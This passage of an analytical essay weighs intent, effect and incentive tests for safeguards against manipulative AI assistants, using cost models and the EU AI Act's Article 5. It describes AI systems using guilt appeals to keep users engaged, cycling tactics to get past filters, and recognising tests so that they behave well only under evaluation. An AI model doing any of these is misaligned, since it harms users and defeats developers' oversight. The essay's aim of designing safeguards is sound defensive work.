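These experiments do not support using effects in place of evidence of intent. Cards influenced people despite having no aims, and GPT-4 changed as many minds when told to inform as when told to persuade. A small effect doesn't show a lack of intent either, because a chatbot instructed to change minds can pursue that goal for eight weeks and achieve very little.

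An instructed goal is a better guide to tactics. Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk to language models that played the participants. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies when its task was to help the person decide, 22.3% when it had a covert goal, and 64.5% when it had manipulative instructions. These rates are higher than with real people, so the exact figures matter less than their order. An investigator who finds a hidden persuasive goal in a system's instructions has good reason to search its replies for manipulative tactics. Finding tactics is weaker evidence of an aim, because training on user feedback can make a system use them habitually.

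Tactics are a reasonable proxy for process harm if the list of tactics includes false and misleading claims and someone checks the hard cases, but they are a poor proxy for outcome harm. In the DeepMind study, appeals to guilt were associated with less belief change, and someone who resists such an appeal may feel bad briefly but suffer no other harm.

There is less evidence on whether incentives can be used as a proxy for effects. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models extra training for persuasiveness, the models became more persuasive and less accurate. But that training rewarded persuasion directly. A developer who rewards sales or long conversations rewards persuasion only when it helps produce them, and the system may learn to earn the reward by being useful instead. An investigator who finds such a reward still has to read what the system tells people and measure what happens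 to them.

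## Which wrong verdicts cost a safeguard most

A safeguard that relies on only one of the three tests will miss some manipulation and raise some false alarms. The test that makes the fewest errors isn't always the best choice, because a few serious errors can do more harm than many minor ones.

### What makes an error expensive

How serious a miss is depends first on how much the influence harms one person, then on how many people it reaches and how often. The engagement assistant takes ten minutes from a user, whereas some people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT ended up in hospital. But if the assistant takes ten minutes from each of a million users, they lose a total of about 19 years every evening.

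It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. A shop can refund a bad plan, and someone can later correct a false belief, but nobody can return the time people lost.

False alarms also add up, because a filter that blocks the fitness coach's message on one rainy morning will block it every rainy morning, for everyone who asked for such messages.

The two kinds of error differ most in how easy they are to detect. A man whose coach goes silent notices and can complain. A user who stays because of a guilt appeal usually can't tell that she would otherwise have left, so an investigator has to compare groups of users. If 45% of users stay after the guilt appeal and 30% stay after a plain farewell, the investigator needs about 160 users in each group to detect the difference. If only 31% stay after the guilt appeal, the investigator needs about 33,000 in each group. (Both sample sizes allow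 a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing a real one.) Subtle harm can therefore continue much longer than wrongful blocking, which is a good reason to give misses more weight.

But some false alarms are just as hard to notice. If a filter removes the remark about nurses from the health assistant's reply, the woman who asked about the flu injection won't know that anything is missing.

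### A million conversations

Suppose a safeguard screens a million conversations. In 2,000 of them, the assistant has a habit like the engagement assistant's and harms the user. Another 5,000 contain a harmless nudge, 10,000 contain a push that the user requested, and 3,000 contain a sale that happens to benefit the buyer. The remaining 980,000 are ordinary conversations that none of the tests should flag.

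A false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss, which we can think of as the ten minutes a user needs to find the same help elsewhere. A missed engagement harm counts as 20 units, because the user loses ten minutes to the habit on each of 20 evenings before anyone notices. (We count each affected user only once, so the 2,000 conversations don't include the later evenings.) A missed nudge or sale counts as *c* units, if the safeguard should stop such cases at all.

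| Test | What it stops | Loss if the safeguard should stop only engagement harms | Loss if it should also stop nudges and sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Engagement harms | 0 | 8,000*c* |
| Incentive | Engagement harms and sales | 3,000 | 5,000*c* |
| Intent | Nudges, pushes and sales | 58,000 | 50,000 |

If the safeguard should stop only engagement harms, the effect test makes no errors. The incentive test also stops 3,000 sales that helped the buyers. The intent test misses all 2,000 engagement harms, a loss of 40,000, and stops 18,000 conversations it should allow. On these figures, the intent test is worse than having no safeguard, which would incur the same 40,000 loss but wouldn't stop any conversations.

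Someone could reasonably want to stop the nudges and sales as well. Breakey thinks hiding evidence wrongs people even when it leads them to the truth, and the sales agent would have used the same lines on buyers whom the plan doesn't suit. If these cases should be stopped, the effect test misses all 8,000 of them and the incentive test misses the 5,000 nudges. The intent test catches all 8,000, but it misses the engagement harms and stops the 10,000 requested pushes, for a loss of 40,000 + 10,000 = 50,000.

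The intent test does better than the effect test when 8,000*c* exceeds 50,000, or *c* is above 6.25, and better than the incentive test when *c* is above 10. A missed engagement harm counts as 20, so choosing the intent test over the incentive test on these figures means treating a missed harmless nudge as at least half as bad. That seems too high for a single remark about nurses, but it is more plausible if letting the remark through means letting an assistant manage what its users see on a hundred subjects.

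Most of the intent test's loss comes from its definition, so better measurement wouldn't remove it. The engagement assistant has no aim, so even a perfect test for aims would miss the harms it causes. Klenk's later view replaces the aim with a function. Under that definition, the test would catch the engagement harms, and its losses would fall to 18,000 and 10,000.

### When the tests make mistakes

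These figures are based on perfect measurement, which no investigator has. The effect test's loss of zero is the least realistic, because it requires finding all 2,000 harms among a million conversations without flagging any other conversation.

The effect test does worse than a perfect incentive test if it misses more than 150 of the 2,000 engagement harms, or 7.5%, because each miss adds 20 to the total loss. False alarms can do just as much damage. An error rate of only 0.3% across the other 998,000 conversations produces about 3,000 false alarms, and a rate of 1% produces about five for every real harm.

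The effect test also comes too late for some purposes. When the sales agent recommends the premium plan, nobody knows whether the buyer will travel. If the plan is wrong for 30% of its buyers, as in the phone company's case, there are about 1,290 bad sales alongside the 3,000 good ones. An effect test can tell them apart a year later, but a filter has to act while the buyer is still talking to the agent.

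A developer usually knows what its training rewards, so the incentive test may be easier to apply. But its loss is 3,000 only because the example leaves out clear teaching. Suppose 50,000 of the ordinary conversations are lessons from the tutor trained on exam results. A test that uses only the selection condition flags them all, and its loss rises to 53,000, which is more than the loss with no safeguard. So the investigator must also check whether the influence bypasses people's reasoning, as Pepp and her co-authors require.

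Intent is the hardest of the three to measure, and may be getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, any pre-release test can be misleading. Tests of intent are especially vulnerable, because the intent being tested for could be the model's reason for behaving well.

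### The case for looking at systematic sources

Pepp and her co-authors want a concept of manipulation that picks out systematic sources of bad influence. In an example from their article for Cardiff University, a stranger's face drives Daniel to drink. Nobody could prevent such accidents by regulating strangers' faces, because no process produces faces that have this effect on him. But an algorithm that shows propaganda because propaganda keeps people watching will keep showing it, and will probably find other material that works the same way.

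This is an argument for using the incentive test in a safeguard. If the 2,000 engagement harms all come from one reward for long conversations, the developer can prevent most of them by changing the reward and retraining. A filter would have to catch them one at a time, while the training process kept producing new versions. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. Their suggested remedies include limiting what the system can do to people and penalising it heavily for influencing them. A developer could also train the system on a deliberately wrong model of the world in which its words don't affect, say, the user's mood. The system would then have no incentive to learn how to change that mood.

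Benn and Lazar's *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* offers some philosophical support. It argues that objections to AI systems that use people's data to shape their behaviour, including objections about manipulation, are more convincing when they concern the wider structure in which such systems operate than when they concern what a system does to an individual. The paper is mainly about political legitimacy rather than filter design, but its argument fits cases like the engagement assistant's, where a remark that looks trivial on its own comes from a process that looks more serious.

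Investigators can also apply the incentive test before there are any victims. If they find the reward in a training plan, they don't have to wait for 160 or 33,000 people to read a guilt line.

### The case for looking at aims

A system that plans can change its tactics when a safeguard blocks one of them. Suppose a filter catches 80% of manipulative messages, whatever tactic they use. An assistant with a fixed habit tries its guilt line once and gets through 20% of the time. An assistant that aims to keep the user can notice that its message didn't arrive and try flattery, then a cliffhanger, then a false emergency. If it has five tactics and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

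1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The same filter stops most attempts by the first assistant but only a third of the second assistant's campaigns. An investigator who knows only that an assistant is rewarded for long conversations can't tell which of the two she has. She can find out by checking whether it adapts to keep its influence on the user. Carroll and colleagues take such adaptation as a sign of planning.

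A planning system can switch tactics in the middle of a conversation. A defender of Pepp's approach could point out that training switches tactics too, as it did when Williams and colleagues filtered their training data and the booking assistant swapped one harmful tactic for another. But that switch required more training, so the developer had a chance to inspect the new model before releasing it.

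Failed attempts are the other reason to care about aims. Suppose an assistant tries to talk 100,000 users out of seeing a doctor and succeeds with 100 of them, which raises the share who stay away by 0.1 percentage points. If a fifth of users would have stayed away anyway, two groups of this size typically differ by more than that by chance, so an effect test would probably find nothing. Yet 100 people have gone without care, and the logs contain 100,000 attempts. With a more capable model, the assistant may also persuade more users next year.

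Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers need to evaluate and reduce manipulation attempts whether or not they succeed, because an attempt can itself harm the person, and also because, before release, developers can observe what a model does much more reliably than they can predict what will happen to its users. This supports looking for manipulative tactics, but doesn't by itself require proof of an aim.

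Which argument should carry more weight depends on the system. For a chat companion that repeats a few lines, developers can learn most of what they need for a safeguard from the reward, and a long search for an aim would delay the repair. Knowing the reward is not enough for an agent that can make plans, remember users and act over several weeks. If such an agent has an aim, blocking one tactic may only lead it to try another.

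### What over-blocking costs

Klenk warns against stopping anything that looks like manipulation, as a cautious developer might, because many good things depend on effective influence. Doctors need it to help people live more healthily, and governments need it to reach citizens who also see a great deal of propaganda and fake news.

Suppose a filter blocks all 5,000 harmless nudges, and all of them are about the flu injection. Suppose also that one woman in 20 would have had the injection only because of the nudge, and that the injection spares one in 50 of these women a week in bed. The filter then leaves 250 women unvaccinated, and about five of them spend a week in bed with flu. Divided among the 5,000 blocked messages, those five weeks come to about ten minutes each. Most of the women lose nothing, but the average loss matches the 1 that the example assigns to a false alarm.

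Blocking coaching can do more harm. The doctoral student who gets no message at six o'clock may lose a whole morning's writing. Suppose a filter that should stop only engagement harms flags everything in the four groups. Blocking the nudges and sales does 8,000 units of harm. If blocking each requested push does *w* units, the total is 8,000 + 10,000*w*. This exceeds the 40,000 units of harm done with no safeguard once *w* is above 3.2, which is 32 minutes of lost work at ten minutes a unit. A lost morning is longer than that, so the filter could easily do more harm than the guilt appeals it prevents.

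A tutor has to change what pupils believe, and often how they feel about the subject, so teaching suffers when a developer penalises every change in a pupil's mind. The tutor then avoids difficult explanations or never tells a pupil she is wrong. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar problem with Kenton's broad definition of manipulation, which might wrongly cover a story that plays on people's emotions.

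False alarms do less harm when the safeguard does something milder than blocking. It could have the health assistant explain the biology instead of mentioning the nurses, which would probably serve the woman better than either the nudge or silence. It could also ask the student to confirm on Sunday evening that she still wants the messages. If such a step does a tenth as much harm as wrongly blocking a message, 18,000 false alarms do as much harm as 1,800 wrongly blocked messages. A developer can therefore use a sensitive test to trigger a rewrite or a review, and require stronger evidence before blocking anything.

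### Rules for split verdicts

A safeguard can also combine the tests. The table gives the losses for three simple rules, again assuming perfect measurement and a loss of 1 for every false alarm.

| Rule | What it stops | Loss if the safeguard should stop only engagement harms | Loss if it should also stop nudges and sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tests must say "yes" | None of the four | 40,000 | 40,000 + 8,000*c* |
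| At least two must say "yes" | Engagement harms and sales | 3,000 | 5,000*c* |
| Any one is enough | All four | 18,000 | 10,000 |

Requiring all three tests to be met is attractive when accusing a person or a company, because it leaves little doubt. As a safeguard, the rule is useless here. It catches the swindler but lets all four cases through, so in those cases it prevents no more harm than having no safeguard.

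A safeguard that acts when any one test is positive catches everything worth stopping, but it also stops the push the student requested. It beats the intent test in both columns. If the safeguard should also stop nudges and sales, it beats the effect test when *c* is above 1.25 and the incentive test when *c* is above 2. Its weakness is that it ignores the student's own instructions. Exempting pushes that the user has validly authorised would reduce the loss by 10,000 in either column, to 8,000 in one and zero in the other. However, someone would have to check the authorisation, or operators would add a line about consent to their terms of service and claim the exemption for everything.

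The rule that requires two tests has the same losses as the incentive test in this example. It does better on other cases because it passes the clear explanation of fractions and stops the spiteful man's chatbot. But it lets the hidden study about vaccinated parents through, and the developer has to run all three tests on every conversation.

A staged rule avoids that expense by using each test when the evidence for it is easiest to get.

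1. While designing the system, the developer checks incentives. It asks what the training rewards, who earns money from the system, and whether changing people is a way to obtain either. For the engagement assistant, this exposes the reward for long conversations. For the sales agent, it exposes the reward for every completed sale, suitable or not.
2. Before release, the developer checks tactics. Testers can say goodbye to the assistant a few hundred times, or replay a sales conversation with different needs. They should also compare what the health assistant tells users with the evidence it had. Where the developer publishes rules for its models' behaviour, the testers can use those rules as a checklist.
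3. Once people are using the system, the developer measures effects, preferably by giving randomly chosen groups different versions. It should look separately at lonely or otherwise vulnerable users, whose losses can disappear in an average.
4. After an incident, investigators look for intent. They change what works on the user, offer the system new means, and examine its internal activity if they can.

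Suppose changing the reward prevents 90% of the engagement harms, a check on tactics then catches half of the rest, and a check on effects catches half of what remains. The number of harms falls from 2,000 to 200, then 100, then 50, at a cost of 1,000. An effect test alone that catches half of the original 2,000 leaves 1,000 harms, at a cost of 20,000. This comparison leaves out false alarms and assumes that each stage works equally well on whatever the previous one missed, though in practice the harms that escape one check may be the kind that also escape the next.

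Leaving intent until last makes sense for the four cases, because investigators can change the engagement assistant's reward without knowing whether it has an aim. Intent matters more when they decide how far to extend a repair. Retraining and testing the new version may be enough to fix a habit, but if the system has an aim, investigators should expect it to use other tactics and should distrust its earlier test results.

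But waiting for an incident is dangerous when the first one could be irreversible, or when the system can detect tests and so could pass the second stage and cause harm afterwards. A developer should look for intent earlier in systems that plan over long periods or advise people on matters such as suicide, medicine or their life savings. The search may still fail to find an aim, so the developer also needs to limit what the system can do, whatever the result.

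### The European Union's rule

The EU AI Act's *Chapter II* contains a legal rule for split verdicts. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Point (a) has kept the same wording since the Act became law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July to add bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

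The Act accepts either intent or effect as the link between the technique and the person's behaviour, but always requires significant harm. It has no separate condition about incentives. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only systems meant to change behaviour, and later amendments added systems that have that effect.

In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025), the European Commission interprets this text to mean that intent to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary. The objective may belong to the company that made the system, the company that uses it, or the system itself. The guidelines are not binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and the EU's Court of Justice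 gives the final interpretation.

The table applies the article to the four original cases.

| Case | Prohibited technique? | Materially distorted decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement assistant | Probably | Arguable | Not from ten minutes |
| Nudge | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Requested push | Doubtful | No | No |
| Sales agent | Arguable | Arguable | No |

The ban therefore probably covers none of them, the same result as under the rule that requires all three tests, but for different reasons. The engagement assistant falls outside the three-test rule because it has no aim, and outside the Act because losing ten minutes isn't a significant harm.

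The first column depends on the word "purposefully". A strict reading might require a purpose, which the engagement assistant lacks. The Commission reads the word more broadly, as covering techniques that someone designed to undermine free choice or that objectively aim to do so. It says the ban also applies to systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, for example because they learned to exploit human feedback in training, which describes the engagement assistant well.

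The Commission makes an exception for "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. It doesn't explain in detail how to separate incidental behaviour from learned behaviour, but the selection condition would be one way to do so. Under that condition, the message that the engagement assistant produced by chance, before training had rewarded it, was incidental, while the guilt line after 20 rounds of training was learned.

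The Commission judges whether harm is significant by its severity, context and cumulative effects, scale and intensity, the vulnerability of the people affected, and its duration and reversibility. These factors are close to those that make missing a case of manipulation harmful, and they could change the verdict on the engagement assistant. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addictive behaviour, with possible harms including suicide. If the guilt line had that effect on lonely users, the ban could apply even though nobody had planned the effect.

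The Commission also discusses a well-being chatbot that pushes users into dangerous habits, such as excessive exercise without rest or water. The ban would cover it if the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, and had not taken precautions. The ban might apply in the same way to an assistant that shames someone into extreme weight loss at her own request. The original push is much safer because the student knows what the assistant is doing and why. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the guidelines as allowing emotional appeals by systems that are transparent and give accurate information.

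The phone company's agent is harder to judge when we consider all 1,000 customers. The 300 unsuited buyers lose $27,000 in total, but only $90 each. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but also says the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. On that reading, a company could take $90 from each of a million people without breaking Article 5(1)(a). Akbulut and colleagues study harms below the legal threshold, partly because small individual losses can add up to a large loss to society.

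The high threshold is easier to defend in a law than in a filter. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission cites the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. A company may lose its product because of a regulator's false alarm, while a user may lose ten minutes because of a filter's. A developer who used the legal threshold in its own filter would let through every guilt-tripping message that fell short of serious harm.

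Other laws still apply below the threshold. EU consumer law forbids misleading commercial practices that are likely to make an average consumer buy something she otherwise would not, and the Commission notes that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. The baker who bought a roaming plan and stayed at home would have a better chance of getting her $90 back under those rules.
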